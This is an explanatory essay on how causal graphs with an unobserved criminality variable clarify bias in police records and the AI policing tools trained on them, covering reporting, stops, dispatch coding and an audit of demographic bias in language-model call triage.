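# Reporting and stop selection in police data: what causal graphs with unobserved criminality say about AI policing tools

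## Police records, the tools trained on them, and how to read a causal graph

Police departments keep records of the emergency calls they receive, the people they stop, and the citations, arrests and uses of force that follow. Since the late 2000s, departments and software companies have trained statistical models on these records, mostly to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Such models may learn patterns of policing as well as offending, because the records mix the two. They omit offences that nobody reports and no officer sees, but include stops of innocent people.

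*What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that crime concentrates in particular places and among a small share of people, a pattern that police records should reflect. It also warns that historical police data show where police have looked. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the chance of a crime becoming known to police varies considerably with race, sex and age. Developers who train a model to predict arrests use the arrest as a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the offence, so the model learns that variation too.

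Separating the two requires a description of how an incident becomes a record. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives this description as a causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. The graph includes a variable for whether the person committed an offence, which police files never record directly.

### The tools

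Some AI policing tools learn from old records, some create new ones, and a few do both.

Place-based prediction learns from past records. Hot spots policing is an older, simpler practice in which analysts find the areas with the most recorded crime and commanders send officers there. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes how forecasting models grew out of this practice by adding changes over time. The best-known commercial product, PredPol (later Geolitica), adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the surrounding area, and the software ranks boxes on the map roughly 500 feet across. Patrols sent to those boxes then produce more records. Risk terrain modelling relies less on past crime. It maps features such as bus stops, liquor stores and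 vacant properties, but analysts still need recorded crimes to find out which features matter.

Tools that score individuals are also trained on records. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, launched in 2012, scored residents from 0 to 500 on their predicted likelihood of being involved in violence, as shooter or victim. According to R Street Institute, the city's inspector general complained, among other things, that the programme attached consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction. In England, Durham Constabulary's HART tool gave officers a similar kind of prediction to help them make police bail decisions.

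In gunshot detection, microphones pick up a bang, software classifies the sound, and an alert sends officers to the location, even if nobody there called the police. The software learns from audio, so old arrest records don't shape it, but every alert is a new report, whether or not it is correct.

Face recognition software learns from photographs of faces. In live use, it compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist, and a match draws police attention to someone who would otherwise have walked past. In retrospective use, an investigator searches stored photographs for a face from an incident already on file, which adds a suspect to an existing report. The software doesn't learn who offends in either use, but police records can still enter through the list it searches, for instance when that list holds custody photographs.

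AI triage of emergency calls begins after a caller has made a report. The software classifies the call, ranks its urgency or helps to dispatch a patrol, so it affects which reports lead to an encounter. If developers train it on past calls and the grades dispatchers gave them, it too learns from police records, specifically from dispatchers' judgement.

Vendors increasingly sell tools in more than one of these categories. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter and known for its gunshot detectors, took over Geolitica's clients and now sells prediction software as part of a wider suite. One company can supply both the sensors that create reports and the models trained on police records.

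### Present use and law

Stand-alone forecasting has largely receded in the United States. Chicago ended its list in 2019, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year. R Street Institute finds that prediction has since moved into broader products such as real-time crime centres. Federal agents use it too. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) reports that police use of AI is growing across the country while state legislatures and departments are still writing the rules. New York's lawmakers were still weighing how much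 oversight to require at the end of November, according to *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (Wooten, 2026). British police use face recognition both live and retrospectively, under rules that Jorgensen and colleagues call primarily voluntary. As of 2025, the government's register of algorithmic tools held two entries from police forces. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* describes rapid growth in AI use in emergency call centres.

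Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts about a criminal activity. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, because of the word "solely", a system can fall outside the ban if the assessment includes other elements that are real, substantial and meaningful. R Street Institute's summary of the rule omits that word. Individual risk scores that fall outside the ban for this reason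 count as high-risk, as do remote face recognition and emergency-call triage, under the list reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A separate ban covers live face recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions that include searches for missing people. According to the European Commission's examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page, gunshot detection and place-based forecasts that profile nobody fall outside the law-enforcement part of the high-risk list.

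### Arrows and common causes

The AI Act classifies tools largely by whether they single out a person. We can infer little from this classification about what a tool has learned, because a forecast for an area and a risk score for a person can be based on the same arrest records, with the same omissions. A causal graph helps because it shows where the data come from.

A causal graph of this kind is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first may directly affect the second. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the start. In the graph rain → wet pavement → fall, rain affects falls only by wetting the pavement, so there is no arrow from rain straight to fall. Drying the pavement would break the connection. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a drawn arrow allows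 for a tiny or zero effect, while a missing arrow rules out any direct effect.

Two variables can be associated without either affecting the other. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better, for example. Age is a common cause of both, so the causal graph has an arrow from age to foot size and another from age to reading ability. Among children of the same age, the association disappears if age fully explains it.

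### Observing race and intervening on it

Children with larger shoes tend to read better because they are older, but giving a child larger shoes does not improve the child's reading. Causal notation uses the do-operator to distinguish observing a value from setting it. P(Y | D = d) is the probability of Y among cases where D equals d. P(Y | do(D = d)) is the probability of Y if someone set D to d and left alone everything that D does not affect.

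The distinction matters a good deal for race. A hypothetical town has 1,000 incidents, half involving majority people and half involving minority people. The example leaves out, for now, whether anyone committed an offence. Of the 500 minority incidents, 400 happen in the north of town and 100 in the south. Of the 500 majority incidents, 100 happen in the north and 400 in the south. Police take action in 30 percent of northern incidents and 10 percent of southern ones, regardless of race.

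In the observed data, police act in 130 of the 500 incidents involving minority people (120 in the north and 10 in the south), or 26 percent, and in 70 of the 500 involving majority people, or 14 percent. If we intervened so that officers perceived everyone as a minority member, but left every incident where it took place, police would act in 150 of the 500 incidents in the north and 50 of the 500 in the south, or 20 percent overall. The rate would also be 20 percent if officers perceived everyone as a majority member. The 12-point gap in the records therefore comes entirely from where the incidents happened.

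The calculation follows a general formula. When context U accounts for all the common causes of D and Y,

P(Y = 1 | do(D = d)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | D = d, U = u) × P(U = u), summed over the contexts u.

This formula averages the action rates for race d across contexts, weighting each context by its share of the whole town. The raw comparison weights them by each group's own mix of contexts. A zero here does not mean the town is fair, because the do-question concerns only perceived race, with place held fixed. Residents of the north might reasonably ask why police act three times as often there.

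Han and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of setting someone's race is controversial. They intervene instead on perceived race, imagining two people in the same context who are identical except for the race that others take them to be. Scholars who regard racial categories as socially constructed raise a deeper objection, because they doubt that race is a single thing one could change while holding the rest of a person's life constant. Han and colleagues do not answer this objection. They say that large police datasets prevent them from taking a constructivist approach, and they follow the existing causal literature on police bias.

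### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In a second town with the same 1,000 incidents, officers act in 26 percent of minority incidents and 14 percent of majority incidents, in both the north and the south. The difference is due entirely to the race officers perceive, so the effect of perceived race is the full 12 percentage points.

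Suppose each town publishes a file with two columns, race and action. Both files show action in 130 of 500 records for one group and 70 of 500 for the other. In the first town perceived race has no effect, and in the second it accounts for the whole gap, but no analysis of those two columns can distinguish the towns. Ten million more rows would only make the estimates of 26% and 14% more precise. The effect becomes identifiable if we add a column for district and assume that nothing else affects both race and action. The formula then gives a gap of zero for the first town and 12 points for the second.

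Sometimes the data and assumptions rule out many values but leave more than one possible. The analyst then reports a range, usually called bounds.

### Colliders

Comparing like with like, the remedy used so far for misleading comparisons, can itself mislead when the cases are matched on a collider. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, each shown in the graph as an arrow into it. Selecting cases by its value can make those causes appear related even when they are not.

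Suppose 400 new restaurants open. Half have good food and half have a good location, and the two are independent, so each of the four combinations has 100 restaurants. After a year, the 100 with neither advantage have closed, and a guidebook covers the 300 that remain. Half of the guidebook's 200 restaurants in good locations have good food, compared with all 100 in poor locations. A reader would see worse food in good locations, although the two were unrelated among the original 400. The link appears only because the guidebook leaves out the restaurants with neither advantage.

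Selection can create a false association even when it is less strict than this. Suppose 90 percent of restaurants with both advantages survive, 50 percent of those with one, and 10 percent of those with neither. Among the survivors, 64 percent of restaurants in good locations have good food, compared with 83 percent of those in poor locations. The effect depends on how the causes combine. If the survival rates are instead 80 percent with both advantages, 40 percent with either one, and 20 percent with neither, each advantage doubles the chance of survival whether or not the restaurant has the other. Good food is then found in 67 percent of survivors in both kinds of location, so no false association appears. Selecting on a collider can therefore distort a comparison, but the size of the distortion depends on numbers that can't be learned from the survivors alone.

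### The graph of police records

Han and colleagues' graph has six variables and describes one incident involving one person. Context (the place, social and economic conditions, and other circumstances) has an arrow to each of the other five. The arrow from context to race is there because place and circumstances influence who is likely to be involved, as with the two districts above. Race and criminality (whether the person committed an offence in this incident) each have arrows to the report, the stop and the action. There are also arrows from the report to the stop and from the stop to the action.

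The graph has six variables, and arrows join thirteen of the fifteen possible pairs. No arrow runs from report to action, because in this set-up police act on a person only after a stop. There is also no arrow between race and criminality, because the graph assumes that they are independent given the context. Han and colleagues call this the key and only assumption in their graph.

The stop is a collider, with arrows coming in from race, criminality, context and the report. A file of police stops is therefore like the guidebook, and so is a file of reported incidents. Han and colleagues enter "yes" for the report in their list of what is observed, and the table below follows that list. The "yes" needs qualifying, because police know only of the incidents that reached them, and an incident that nobody reported has no row in the file.

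| Symbol | Variable | Meaning | Observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Race | The person's race as others perceive it, majority or minority | Yes |
| U | Context | Place, social and economic conditions, other circumstances | Partly |
| C | Criminality | Whether the person committed an offence in this incident | No |
| R | Report | Whether the incident reached the police | Yes |
| M | Stop | Whether police stopped the person | Yes |
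| Y | Action | Whether a warning, citation, arrest, use of force or similar step followed | Yes |

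## Criminality as an unobserved variable

In Han and colleagues' graph, criminality (C) is 1 if the person committed an offence in the incident at hand and 0 if not. Police files contain similar information, such as arrests and past convictions, but each can differ from C.

Suppose a man takes a jacket from a shop and nobody notices. In his case C is 1, though no report, stop or arrest follows. Then a guard mistakes another customer for a thief, and police arrest her. In her case C is 0, even if she pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner. A conviction is a court's finding about C, and courts sometimes convict innocent people and acquit guilty ones.

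C records whether a particular incident involves an offence, so it is also distinct from a person's lasting propensity to offend and from a neighbourhood's crime rate. C = 0 when a patrol stops a man with ten burglary convictions on his way home from work, and C = 1 when a retired teacher with a clean record drives home drunk. On a street where six in ten incidents involve an offence, each incident still has a C of either 0 or 1.

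An officer's suspicion is a belief about C, and the neighbourhood can influence that belief. Under New York's stop-and-frisk programme, officers could briefly detain, question and search people on "reasonable suspicion" of a crime. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), being in a "high-crime area" legally lowers the threshold for such suspicion. The same innocent behaviour may therefore give police grounds for a stop on one street but not on another.

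C also depends on the law in force. An adult who carries a little cannabis from a state that allows it into one that doesn't can go from C = 0 to C = 1 without otherwise changing their behavior.

### Why the graph includes it

Suppose police receive reports about 100 majority people and 100 minority people in the same context, and act against 40 of the majority people and 50 of the minority people. Two different explanations could account for these counts. In the first, 50 of the majority people and 75 of the minority people committed an offence, and officers acted against 60 percent of offenders and 20 percent of innocent people in both groups. In the second, 50 people in each group committed an offence, and officers acted against 20 percent of innocent people in both groups, but against 60 percent of majority offenders and 80 percent of minority offenders. Without observing criminality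 (C), nobody can tell whether the ten extra actions against minority people were a response to different conduct or to race.

Han and colleagues add criminality as a variable because, they argue, one has to know whether there was a crime to judge whether force was justified. They also blame its absence for a public dispute between two earlier teams, led by Knox and by Gaebler, over how to measure bias in police records. That explanation is probably too simple, because Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, already hold "criminal activity" fixed in the comparison they define, along with location and time of day, although they don't include it as a separate variable in their model.

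Han and colleagues include C in the graph but never estimate it for anyone. They use it to define equal treatment, then look for consequences of equal treatment that they can check without knowing C's values.

### An earlier hidden "Criminality"

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues had already used a hidden variable called Criminality in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group. As an illustration, they modelled 38,609 stops of men by New York police in 2014. Officers had recorded whether they frisked, searched, arrested or used force against each man, and whether he carried a weapon. Kusner and colleagues modelled these records as depending on each man's race and his Criminality, which they assumed to be independent of race. According to the fitted model, there would have been 3,722 arrests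 instead of 5,659 if every man had been White, and 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic.

This Criminality is a different quantity from C. It covers whatever else about the man influenced the police and was unrelated to his race, and the model infers it largely from what officers did. If officers search nervous-looking men more often, a man can score high on Criminality because he looked nervous, even if he has committed no offence.

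Independence between race and offending is also harder to defend here, because Kusner and colleagues assume it among men whom police had already stopped. A stop is a collider, so selecting on it can link race and offending. If officers stop minority men on weaker grounds, a larger share of the minority men they stop will be innocent, even where both groups offend at the same rate.

The fitted numbers are rough too. If race and Criminality are independent, setting every man's race to White should give the arrest rate observed among White men, 12.1 percent, or about 4,670 arrests. The model's figure is almost a thousand lower. Kusner and colleagues say they do not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model.

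### Independence given context

Han and colleagues' own assumption concerns all incidents, before anyone reports them or makes a stop:

P(C = 1 | D = majority, U = u) = P(C = 1 | D = minority, U = u), for every context u.

Their reason is that "it is the context that makes someone criminal (or not), not their race." The assumption still allows the two groups to have different overall offence rates. In the hypothetical town, four in five minority incidents are in the north and four in five majority incidents are in the south. If 60 percent of northern incidents and 20 percent of southern ones involve an offence in both groups, the overall share is 52 percent for minority people and 28 percent for majority people.

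Criminologists have long debated a similar assumption. In 1995 Robert Sampson and William Julius Wilson argued that violent crime has the same underlying causes among Black and White Americans, and that the gap between them comes largely from the very different neighbourhoods they live in. This thesis became known as "racial invariance". Sampson, Wilson and Katz reviewed two decades of tests in *Reassessing "Toward a Theory of Race, Crime, and Urban Inequality"* (2018) and found broad but qualified support. Neighbourhood disadvantage predicts violence in both groups, and the racial gap shrinks once researchers control for it; in Baton Rouge, the gap disappeared. In a national study, Black Americans' excess risk of serious violent victimisation fell from 71 percent to 22 percent after controls for poverty, urban residence, age and employment.

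This evidence supports a weaker claim than the graph requires. Sampson and colleagues argue that the same conditions raise violence in both groups, though not necessarily by the same amount, and they make no claims about white-collar crime. The graph requires both groups to have equal offence rates within every context, for whatever offences C covers.

Some of the tests also rely on police records. *Scope And Conceptual Issues In Testing The Race-Crime Invariance Thesis* used arrest data from California and New York. If police arrest Black and White offenders at different rates, arrests cannot show whether the two groups offend at the same rate. Homicide figures are more trustworthy, and Sampson and colleagues focus on them partly because researchers widely consider them reliable.

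### How complete context has to be

Context only has to include the causes of crime that would otherwise remain associated with race. In the town, the district is enough, and the assumption fails without it.

Most of the studies that Sampson and colleagues review leave some racial gap unexplained. They argue that this does not point to causes unique to one race, because no study has measured everything that race stands for in the United States, including poverty passed down over generations. That is a reasonable defence of a theory, but it is weaker support for an assumption in a statistical test. Han and colleagues say that context may represent social, economic and "all other conditions" that might lead someone to commit a crime. If context is defined that broadly, independence is close to true by definition. But their data analysis uses the police precinct as the measure of context, so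 independence there depends on how much of those conditions the precinct captures.

A more detailed context makes the assumption safer but leaves fewer people to compare. Sampson and Wilson found in 1995 that the most deprived urban areas where White people lived were considerably better off than the average Black community. If context includes the full extent of neighbourhood deprivation, some contexts may contain almost no people from the majority group.

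The share of offenders among persons of interest also depends on what counts as an incident. Han and colleagues start from incidents that "demand the attention" of law enforcement. If onlookers find a minority teenager on a corner more alarming than a majority teenager, more innocent minority people become persons of interest. The share of offenders then differs by race, even on the same street.

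Police data can't settle any of this. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) makes the same point about a related assumption, that police encounters are comparable across race, and adds that this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. The paper therefore measures how much conclusions about force in New York stops change as the assumption fails by larger amounts. Han and colleagues do rerun their analysis with much smaller areas in place of precincts, and report qualitatively unchanged results. This gives some reassurance about geographic differences, but not about differences between people who live on the same block.

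### Whether race shapes context

The graph's arrow from context to race makes sense for a single incident but less sense over a lifetime, because landlords and lenders have affected where people live by treating them differently by race. In a separate example about neighbourhood arrest rates, Kusner and colleagues draw location as depending on race because of historically segregated housing.

The independence assumption can still hold if the arrow is reversed. If race affects offending only through context, then knowing race doesn't help predict offending once we know the context, just as knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict falls once we know whether the pavement is wet.

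The difficulty comes when something else affects both context and offending. Family income, for example, influences where people live and may influence whether they offend. If race and income both have arrows into neighbourhood, the neighbourhood is a collider, and comparing people within it can create a link between race and income. This is a realistic worry because, according to Chicago research cited by Sampson and colleagues, Black residents who are not poor live, on average, in poorer neighbourhoods than White residents who are poor. So within one neighbourhood, the White residents may well be the poorer group. Including income as well as place in the context would deal with this particular problem.

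The direction of the arrow also affects what counts as an effect of race. If race affects where someone lives, then living in a heavily policed district is part of the effect of race on that person, and holding context fixed removes that part from the comparison. Knox and colleagues also hold the place of the encounter fixed, and they warn that their method leaves out earlier decisions, such as sending more officers to communities of colour. They accept that those decisions could make policing racially biased even if every encounter went the same way regardless of race.

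Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that a causal effect of race doesn't require holding everything else equal. In one example, a prosecutor reads arrest files. A researcher can compare the prosecutor's response to a Black and a White person who were both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The researcher can also compare a Black person arrested in Brownsville with a White person arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, since each place is more typical for that group. Leavitt treats both as well-defined effects of race, suited to different questions. In the hypothetical town, the effect is zero if the district is held equal, and it is the full 12-point gap if each group keeps its own mix of districts.

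The choice can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters and found a preference for Hispanic candidates under the second kind of comparison but none under the first. That experiment assigned its materials at random, but police records have no such randomisation, so an analyst who prefers the broader question still has to justify the comparison.

### Race as a cause

All of these comparisons involve an imagined change of race. Han and colleagues change only the race that others perceive. Knox and colleagues imagine replacing the civilian with a person of another race, at the same place and time and with the same criminal activity. The replacement has their own skin tone, dialect and clothing, so the comparison doesn't require imagining a person who is identical except for race.

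Some scholars think such repairs don't address the main problem. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the model of discrimination as a "treatment effect of race" is itself wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use sex as their example. A causal graph treats sex and its social consequences as separate things that a researcher could alter independently. In their view, many of those supposed consequences are part of what sex is as a social status, so altering them changes the category itself.

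*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024) extends the argument to perceived race. It cites psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black than when he was White. If that is right, perceived race changes what conduct appears to be to an officer, who does not register the two separately and then combine them.

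C is what the person did, not what an officer saw, so Han and colleagues can in principle hold it fixed. This works well for burglary, but someone has to judge whether a push is assault or whether shouting in the street is disorderly conduct. If race affects that judgement, C probably does not have a value independent of race.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that race can be a cause even though it is socially constructed. They compare it to colour. A bird that has learned to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, although nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. Similarly, race can make the difference to an outcome even though changing it means changing some of the features that constitute it. Researchers must then specify which features those are, and their choice can change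 what they conclude about discrimination.

The critics ask for something similar. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that researchers who test for discrimination must defend a view of what race is and of what fair treatment requires, because the researchers cannot determine from the data alone what to hold fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not claim that such tests are impossible. Han and colleagues state that they hold context and criminality fixed, but they spend much less time justifying that choice.

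### Criminality as a product of law and policing

Criminality is open to a similar objection. Legislators decide which acts are offences, and police and courts decide what vaguely worded laws cover in practice. Treating C as a plain fact can make those decisions look like features of the person, especially since "criminality" sounds like a trait.

A single yes-or-no variable also does not show how serious an offence was. Murder and illegally drinking beer in a park both count as C = 1. If offenders from one group commit more serious offences in the same context, police may act against them more often for that reason, but the graph has no separate variable for seriousness.

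Measuring offending without police records is also hard. Kohler-Hausmann's article opens with a court case in which an expert tried to establish how often Hispanic drivers in Alamance County, North Carolina, broke traffic laws. The judge did not accept the method as scientific and did not believe the expert could identify Hispanic drivers by sight.

Offending is real even though it is unobserved. Sampson and colleagues regard both discrimination and racial differences in violent offending and victimisation as real, and they criticise scholars who denied racial differences in violence and looked only at police bias and faulty statistics. Black Americans were about six times as likely as White Americans to die by homicide in each year from 1999 to 2008, and a count of homicide victims depends little on where officers patrol. The objection to police data has more force for minor offences, where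 officers have more discretion over what to notice and how to classify it. An arrest file that mixes homicides with disorderly conduct therefore contains labels of very different quality.

### Crime data in a just society

Even a perfect record of C would not settle whether police ought to act on it. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems that direct patrols. One forecasts crime from historical data. After someone reports a violent crime, the other searches footage from cameras spread evenly across the city. Both send officers disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods, yet the forecasting system seems less fair.

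Loi and colleagues distinguish historical crime data from camera footage by asking whether each would still indicate crime in a similar world without the relevant injustice. They accept that historical data predict crime in the actual world. But they trace the link between minority neighbourhoods and crime back through poverty, scarce jobs, underfunded schools and disinvestment to segregation and redlining, the practice of denying mortgages and other services to Black neighbourhoods. Without that history, they argue, crime would be more evenly spread, and the locations of past crimes would do little to predict those of future ones. Footage passes the test because a camera would still record an assault.

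Loi and colleagues imagine removing an unjust practice rather than changing anyone's race, so they think they avoid Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. They consider the reply that redlining has shaped so much of society that nobody can remove it and leave the rest in place. They answer that some mechanisms, such as a camera's optics or a witness's memory, clearly do not depend on redlining, and that reasonable confidence about the alternative world is enough.

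That answer works better for cameras than for crime data. Some crime would cluster in any society, and Loi and colleagues name busy stations, nightlife districts and a run of burglaries on one block as cases where past crime passes the test. They don't estimate how much recorded crime falls into such cases. A forecasting model trained on a whole city's records learns from both pickpocketing at the station and shootings in a neglected district, so its forecast can pass the test for one part of the city and fail for another.

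Failing does not mean that police must discard the data. Loi and colleagues call for more caution with punitive responses, such as extra patrols or stops. For supportive responses, such as better street lighting or community mediation, they think the unjust origin of the pattern is a further reason to use the evidence.

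## How reporting, stopping and action each filter the record

Arrest records result from decisions by several people, none of whom can be certain whether an offence took place. Han and colleagues' graph has three stages: the report (R), the stop (M) and the action (Y). At each stage, some offenders drop out of the record and some innocent people remain in it.

### Offences that police never hear about

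A victim, witness, relative, school official or workplace manager may call the police. Police files omit incidents that nobody reports, so estimates of unreported crime come from asking victims.

Interviewers for the US National Crime Victimization Survey ask a national sample of people aged 12 or over about crimes they experienced in the previous six months, and whether police found out. The latest reporting rates are in *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025).

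| Offence | Share reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 75% |
| Robbery | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 41% |
| Simple assault | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 24% |
| All violent offences in the survey | 48% |
| All property offences in the survey | 30% |

A stolen car is about three times as likely to come to police attention as a sexual assault. Victims who don't report may fear reprisal, want to keep the offender out of trouble, doubt that police would help, or consider the matter private or trivial.

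The figures for single offences are rough. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of offences reported rose from 42 to 73 percent for robbery and fell from 46 to 24 percent for rape and sexual assault. Both changes are statistically significant, but reporting habits rarely change that fast, and the 2024 figures come from only about half the usual sample.

Tapp and Coen also report that police learned of 51 percent of violent victimisations of Black people, 48 percent for both White and Hispanic people, and 40 percent for Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. A year earlier the figures were 56 percent for Black victims and 42 percent for White victims. Neither change is statistically significant, so the apparent narrowing of the gap may be noise.

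In the causal graph, however, race (D) is the race of the person of interest, and the victim's race is a poor substitute for it. Only about half of violent incidents with a White victim involved an offender the victim described as White, and the same was true of Black victims and Black offenders. In nearly a fifth of incidents, the victim did not know the offender's race.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, switched fully to a new questionnaire in January 2025. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives the first results but no reporting rates, and the final report is due in 2027. Interviewers used both questionnaires in 2024, however, and the rate of violent victimisation was 28.7 per 1,000 people with the new one, compared with 23.3 with the old. The rate for rape and sexual assault was 3.2 instead of 2.0, while the rate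 for robbery was 2.2 with both. In *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026), the crime analyst Jeff Asher notes that the difference was generally larger for crimes that more often go unreported. The true reporting rate for violence is therefore probably below 48 percent. If police heard about none of the additional violence, it would be 39 percent.

The survey excludes homicide because interviewers can't question the victim. Police data are the better source for that crime, and *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2026) includes it only in the police-based series. The survey also covers only crimes against people and their households, which leaves out shoplifting and offences with no direct victim, such as drug possession. Nobody can look up what share of drug offences police learn about, as they can for burglary.

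Willingness to report also varies from place to place. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) summarises research in which residents who saw the police as legitimate were more willing to report crime. Residents of poorer neighbourhoods were less willing, though a later analysis found this only among men. Because neighbourhoods differ in racial makeup, local differences in reporting can produce racial differences in citywide police data.

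Some offences are missing from the record even though a victim called, because police decide whether to log the complaint as a crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research from Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the White working class. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. The paper nevertheless treats reporting and recording as one step, because police forces almost never release the data needed to separate them. Han and colleagues' graph also uses one variable for both, so R = 1 can mean either that somebody called or that police logged the call.

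### Innocent people whom others report

A caller who sees a man pulling at a car door has to guess whether he is a thief or an owner who has lost his keys. If the caller mistakes the owner for a thief and police receive the report, the incident has R = 1 and C = 0. The victimisation survey can't count such calls, because its questions are about crimes that people experienced.

Police databases aren't much help in counting mistaken reports either. Officers who find that nothing happened may close a case as "unfounded". Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, say there is evidence that the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System, the main US database of individual crimes, does not track these cases. Many mistaken reports would therefore be missing from its data.

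There is little direct evidence on whether callers report innocent people at different rates by race. Han and colleagues treat over-reporting as a possible explanation for patterns in their data but do not measure it. Measuring it would require knowing how many innocent people of each race callers saw and did not report.

Under-reporting and over-reporting affect a comparison between groups differently. If callers report half of all offences in both groups, the number of recorded offenders in each group stays proportional to the true number. If callers also report innocent minority people more readily, the number of minority people in the records rises with no change in offending.

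### From the call to the dispatch

Between the call and any stop, call-takers and dispatchers decide how police will respond. *Coding Bias* (Pandey, 2024) describes this step in Columbus, Ohio. A call-taker, who cannot see the scene, types a short summary and assigns a priority and one of nearly 130 codes. The code is often chosen in seconds, and it affects who is sent. A call about a suicidal man holding a gun, for example, could fit either of two codes. "Person with a gun" requires at least two officers, one of them trained with a shotgun or rifle, along with a sergeant and a helicopter. "Suicide attempt" requires two officers, one of them with crisis training.

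The dispatch file contains the final code and priority, the times, the location, the caller's name and address, and the officers who responded. If a caller reports a gun, the code doesn't show how sure the call-taker was that there was a gun, or that it was real.

Pandey studied Columbus calls from 2015 to 2023 that may have involved a gun. He or she used a language model to sort the call-takers' summaries into 275 groups of similar incidents, then compared calls about White and non-White people within the same group and police precinct. In domestic conflicts, calls about non-White people were 9.6 percentage points, or about a third, more likely to receive the "person with a gun" code. The difference was 6.2 points, or 29 percent, in mental health crises and 1.5 points, or about 4 percent, in other gun-related calls.

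The comparison relies on summaries written by the same call-takers whose decisions Pandey was testing. If race influenced what they typed, for example by leading them to emphasise the gun, matching on the summaries would hide part of the bias. If the summaries left out details that justified the more serious code, and those details were more common in calls about non-White people, the estimates would be too high. A call-taker may also be passing on a frightened caller's exaggeration. Even so, a difference of almost ten points between similar calls in the same precinct is hard to dismiss.

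The code can also influence what officers do. In domestic conflicts, officers arrived sooner and were 1.5 percentage points more likely to make an arrest when a non-White person was involved. The arrest difference was no longer statistically significant once Pandey controlled for the dispatch decisions. Pandey calls this suggestive, not causal, and found no such differences in other types of call. In research that Pandey cites, officers facing a person who might be armed relied heavily on information from dispatch and made more shooting errors when it was wrong.

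Han and colleagues' graph has no separate variable for dispatch. The arrows into the stop include the effects of dispatch, so an analyst who finds that race affects stops cannot assume that the patrol officer is responsible.

### Language models as dispatchers

Emergency call centres are short of staff, and some US centres already use AI to triage non-emergency calls. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (May 2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues tested how eleven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, would handle police calls.

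Guey and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of emergency call transcripts, with the two versions in each pair differing in one detail about a person involved. In five pairs, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or gave no race. In another five, one version gave a person a Muslim name or Islamic dress and the other gave neither. In the last five, a person was either female or male. Each model assigned a priority from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response). They ran every version 30 times per model in both English and Mandarin Chinese, with varied opening and closing phrases, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

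They then measured how much the detail changed the average priority. A shift of 0.1 is equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one level. The table gives the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction.

| Detail that changed | English | Mandarin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

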